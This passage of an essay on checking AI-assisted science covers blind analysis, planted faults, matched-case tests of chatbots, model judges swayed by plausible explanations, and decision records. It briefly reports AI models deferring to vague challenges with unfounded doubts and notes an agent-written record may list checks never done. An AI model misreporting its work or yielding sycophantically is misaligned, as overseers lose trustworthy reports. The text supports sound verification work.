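Researchers who can see a result while choosing how to analyse the data may stop looking for errors once it matches their expectations. In a blind analysis, they hide the result until they have finalised the method. For instance, they may add a secret number to every measurement or cover the part of the data where a signal would appear.

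Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agents do all their tuning on simulated data, while the laboratory keeps the real data for the final test. The agent then can't adapt its method to chance features of the real data, and the first run on those data may expose bugs. A laboratory can enforce this by denying the agent permission to read the data, which is more reliable than instructing it not to look. In Schwartz's project, Claude had access to a simulation and so could tune its curves to match it.

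Zhang and Li's experiment is the best evidence that hiding information helps AI agents. The agents followed reversed data far more often when coded names kept them from recognising the genes. Hiding names differs from hiding the result, but both are meant to make the answer depend on the measurements.

Researchers usually think of blinding an analysis only after an anomaly has surprised someone, but they can still blind the follow-up. A colleague could label the chemist's ordinary and deuterated samples A and B, and the model could report whether the peak moved without being told which was which. Preparing coded samples takes little time, but the codes can hide information the model needs, such as the identity of a solvent with a well-known impurity.

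Blinding does not correct for faulty equipment. OPERA's physicists worked blind, deliberately using out-of-date timing values until they had finished the statistical analysis. This kept them from steering the analysis towards a favoured answer, but a loose cable still shifted the result.

### Planted signals

Researchers can also test a whole system, including the people in it, by secretly adding a signal whose cause they know. The best-known example comes from LIGO, a pair of American detectors that sense gravitational waves through tiny movements of mirrors. A small group was allowed to move the mirrors to imitate a wave. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when.

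On 16 September 2010, the LIGO detectors and their European partner Virgo recorded a planted signal that looked like two dense objects spiralling together. Scientists who didn't know it was planted nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong coincidence only once in about 7,000 years. They spent months checking the event and drafted a paper announcing it. The organisers told them the signal was planted at a meeting in California in March 2011.

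The exercise showed that the detectors, software and scientists together could recognise a wave of this kind. Because nobody could dismiss the event as a drill, the scientists checked it as they would have checked a real one. This took a large collaboration months of work. The practice also gave people a new reason to doubt real signals. When LIGO detected its first real wave in 2015, one of the first questions its scientists asked was whether somebody had planted it.

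A laboratory could test an AI agent in the same way by delaying a clock or contaminating a sample and seeing whether the agent identifies the cause. The planted fault must leave no other clue, such as a file name that reveals it.

A single success says little about how often an agent would fail. If an agent finds all of n planted faults, the largest miss rate m that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

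(1 − m)^n = 0.05

With ten faults, m is 26 per cent, and with 30 it is still about 10 per cent. These limits apply only to faults similar to the planted ones.

### Testing a model on matched cases

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, turns the idea of calibration into a procedure for testing a chatbot. A researcher starts with a sound set of results whose interpretation she has checked, then makes copies that each contain one error. She shows each version to the model in a new conversation and asks three questions in order:

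1. a routine request to calculate and evaluate the results;
2. a challenge, in which she tells the model that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, but gives no details;
3. a request to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible or inconsistent.

The sound version is essential because a model that criticises everything would find every planted error, and only the sound version would show that it also reports errors that aren't there.

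Lavinda, a chemist, tried the procedure on a student synthesis of adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide. The sound version yielded about 55.5 per cent.

| Altered detail | Why it is wrong | When the model found it |
|---|---|---|
| Product weighs 4.80 g, not 2.20 g | The yield would be 121 per cent | First answer |
| "Pure" product melts at 133–134 °C, not 151–152 °C | Pure adipic acid melts about 18 degrees higher | First answer |
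| An infrared signal at 3400 cm⁻¹ is assigned to a carbon–oxygen double bond | That signal should be near 1710 cm⁻¹ | First answer |
| Only about a quarter of the required peroxide is present | There is too little to make 2.20 g of product | After the challenge |
| 2.75 litres of cyclohexene, not 2.75 millilitres | The amount is a thousand times too large for a teaching laboratory | After the challenge |

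The model therefore found three of the five errors at first and the other two after the challenge. The line-by-line request found nothing further.

The case of the litres shows how a model's calculation can hide an anomaly. With so much cyclohexene, the peroxide would run out first, so the model calculated the yield from the peroxide and got a believable 51.2 per cent. It then praised the product's purity. When challenged, it identified the probable unit error but kept the yield of 51.2 per cent. With the correct volume, the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is 55.5 per cent. Researchers who test models should therefore score finding an error separately from correcting the results that depend on it.

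The challenge also had a drawback. In all six conversations, the model began its reply by accepting that the teaching assistant might be right. On the sound data, it kept the correct yield but started to raise doubts, and by the third answer it called the melting point "almost too good". A researcher who asks "are you sure?" therefore still has to work out whether the model's reply is a real correction or an unfounded doubt.

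This was a very small pilot, with one run of each of six conversations, all about one reaction. Lavinda used the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, could not tell which model was answering, and graded the answers alone, knowing which data she had altered. Some altered versions changed more than one detail. Even if the five errors were a random sample of chemistry mistakes, finding three would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The design also can't separate the effects of mentioning an assistant, asking the model to check again and simply giving it a second attempt.

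Larger studies support the basic method of planting errors. Lavinda cites one by Omar and colleagues, who inserted a false detail into descriptions of medical cases and collected 5,400 answers from six models. Without special instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50 to 83 per cent of answers. A warning in the prompt made this less frequent but did not eliminate it.

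A laboratory could build its own test cases from old anomalies once someone has confirmed their causes. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Asking another model to check

A second model can review an explanation in a minute, at almost no cost, but it may make the same mistake as a person and accept the explanation because it sounds reasonable.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* describes a test of 14 models that can interpret images. Each model saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation attached to each answer.

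| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 23 |
| A plain justification | 30 | 13 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 29 | 12 |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 30 | 13 |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as they did for the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a laboratory that measured only accuracy would hardly notice the effect. Persuasive language had no effect on average beyond that of a plain justification. After seeing a plausible explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

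When answers came with a plain justification, the judges accepted on average 87 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of the answer. A rejection was stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 2.4 against the answer. A researcher may therefore learn more by asking a second model for objections than for approval, provided that she checks the objections.

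The effect varied between models and was strongest in open-weight ones. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was susceptible on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But telling them to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 23 points and slightly lowered another's, so a laboratory would have to test this instruction on the model it uses.

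The experiment used questions about medical images, charts and pictures, so the percentages may not apply to a model reviewing a spectrum. Its result does agree with two other findings: Zhang and Li's AI judges preferred agents that ignored reversed data, and the models that checked Schwartz's calculation missed terms he found himself. A sensible precaution is to give the second model the data and the claim without the first model's argument. This removes the influence of the explanation but not any mistakes that both models learned from the same literature.

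### Pausing before a decision

Researchers can skip all of these checks if they don't notice that a suggestion has become an assumption. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how this happens. For example, a researcher may choose a measurement because of a speculative mechanism that a model proposed, or turn a preliminary result into the first sentence of an abstract. The paper's term for the outstanding checks is "verification debt".

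Their remedy is to stop at points where a suggestion is about to support a decision, such as when researchers choose a hypothesis, adopt a method, turn a result into a claim or put the claim in a paper. The researcher then goes through five steps, whose initials spell PAUSE:

- Pin down the claim, preferably in her own words.
- Ask what objection or observation could change the decision.
- Uncover the assumptions behind the claim and any rival explanations.
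- Scrutinise the evidence by checking sources, running tests or making observations outside the conversation.
- Exercise judgement by accepting, revising, rejecting or deferring the claim, and record the reason.

The option to defer is especially useful for anomalies, because researchers may feel they have to choose between explanations even when the evidence doesn't favour one. In the T-cell case, Unutmaz could have accepted that sugar chains were involved and deferred judgement on the claim about IL-2 until someone had tested the signal.

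Nobody has yet reported a test of the Socratic Pause. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose comparing it with unrestricted AI use, an ordinary checklist and a delay of the same length, on tasks with planted mistakes. The delay would help show whether any benefit comes simply from having more time to think. Experiments on cognitive forcing give some reason to expect a benefit, but participants disliked the interruptions. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that the steps can become a formality if nobody really checks anything, or if researchers ask the model to justify its own proposal. They recommend a more thorough pause for decisions with greater consequences, so that exploring ideas stays quick.

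### Recording what the model influenced

Many journals ask authors to disclose that they used AI. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that this leaves out which choices the AI shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices. The article appeared in *PLOS Biology* as a Perspective, the journal's format for expert comment, and does not test the proposal.

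UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analyses it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues that a brief disclosure is often enough for help with grammar, but that AI use affecting the substance of the work needs a structured record, including how people verified the output. According to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, disclosure also helps investigators if a problem emerges later.

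A good record of the analysis helps with several of the earlier safeguards. Researchers can correct for the look-elsewhere effect if the record includes every analysis the agent tried, and readers can see whether the analysis was blind if it gives the date on which the researchers fixed the method. But a record that researchers reconstruct from memory at the end will probably omit the ideas they dropped, and one written by the agent may list checks that never took place.

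Software can create much of the record automatically. *TRACE* (2026) describes a working prototype that links a researcher's instructions to the agent's code, the results, the checks and the decision to accept the results. Output that nobody has accepted stays visibly marked as unaccepted, so researchers can review it at their own pace. The paper states that the system does not guarantee better research, and even a complete record would not show that a researcher was right to accept a result.

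### When a review is more than a signature

Most of these practices end with a person approving or rejecting something. Approval is evidence only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad explanation. Suppose 30 of 100 explanations are wrong. If a reviewer approves all the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones, 72 per cent of the approved explanations are right, hardly better than the original 70 per cent. If she approved only six of the wrong ones, 92 per cent would be right. A laboratory can estimate how often a reviewer approves wrong explanations by occasionally planting one among the real ones.

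Reviewers need enough time to check explanations properly. If an agent produces 20 explanations a week and each takes three hours to check, one reviewer would need 60 hours a week. A reviewer with only ten hours can check three properly, or glance at all 20 and sign them. Reviewers are likely to do the latter if their laboratory sets aside no time for checking. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, argues that much of this checking goes unmeasured, and cites a survey of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57 per cent of the managers had fixed or redone colleagues' AI-reliant work.

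Competence is harder to supply, because people develop it by doing the work that AI now does for them. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that early-career researchers may still be acquiring the knowledge they need to recognise a bad answer. In a Turkish experiment that Trattner describes, students who practised with an AI tutor that gave answers did worse in the exam than students who never used it. A version that gave only hints did no harm. In 2013, American regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because automation had weakened their skills. Laboratories could similarly have doctoral students diagnose some anomalies without AI, even when this is slower.

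A competent reviewer who sees only the AI's report can judge whether it is consistent, but not whether it describes the data correctly. In Gu and colleagues' study, an analyst approved a wrong answer after relying on the AI's account to decide what the answer should be. To check the description, a reviewer needs the raw data, the code and sometimes the apparatus itself, as at OPERA, where finding the timing error required measurements of the optical fibre.

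Finally, a reviewer needs the power to reject an explanation or leave the question open. A junior researcher who has to approve a result before the next day's deadline may have the skill to spot a problem but no practical way to act on it. Decision records could help reveal this, since a group that accepts every AI explanation it reviews is either getting remarkably good explanations or conducting reviews that have little effect.

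Little direct evidence shows how much each of these conditions improves scientific decisions. They are better supported as explanations of why reviews fail than as ways to make them succeed. A reviewer may have all four and still share the model's mistaken assumptions.

### Whether checking costs as much as doing the work

A researcher who has to repeat an analysis to trust it might as well have done it herself. Grosso and colleagues acknowledge that as analyses become more complicated, checking an agent's workflow can become as hard as writing it, so the bottleneck moves but remains. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

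But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The reviewer who had given up searching 2,000 lines of code could quickly check the lines ChatGPT picked out. In an extreme case from mathematics, Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, written as about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean. Independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, although they expect that understanding the proof may take years. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. Grosso and colleagues point out that physics has no comparable checker, because the correctness of an analysis depends on probabilities and subject knowledge, and may become clear only in hindsight.

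Researchers also don't have to check every step. The deuterium test takes the chemist a day, and she would need to run it before publishing whether a colleague or a model suggested the solvent reaction. Eulig's regime-shift check takes only one more run of a simulation. A laboratory can match the check to the model's role and reserve demanding checks for claims that others will build on.

A rough calculation shows when AI help is worth having. Suppose a diagnosis would take the chemist 40 hours on her own. A model supplies one in minutes, but 30 per cent of its diagnoses fail her check, and she then has to do the work herself. If a check takes c hours, the expected cost is

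c + 0.3 × 40 = c + 12 hours

This is less than 40 if the check takes less than 28 hours, so the model can save time even when checking is slow. However, the calculation holds only if her check catches every wrong diagnosis. A two-hour check that missed many of them would appear to save more time, but whoever relied on the result would bear the consequences of the errors.

The objection is strongest for a long analysis with no known result to compare it with, no simple test of its conclusion and no way to check its parts separately. A researcher may then have to do a second, independent analysis. The AI would not have saved her any work, but she could compare the two analyses, and any disagreement would give her somewhere to start looking for the error.
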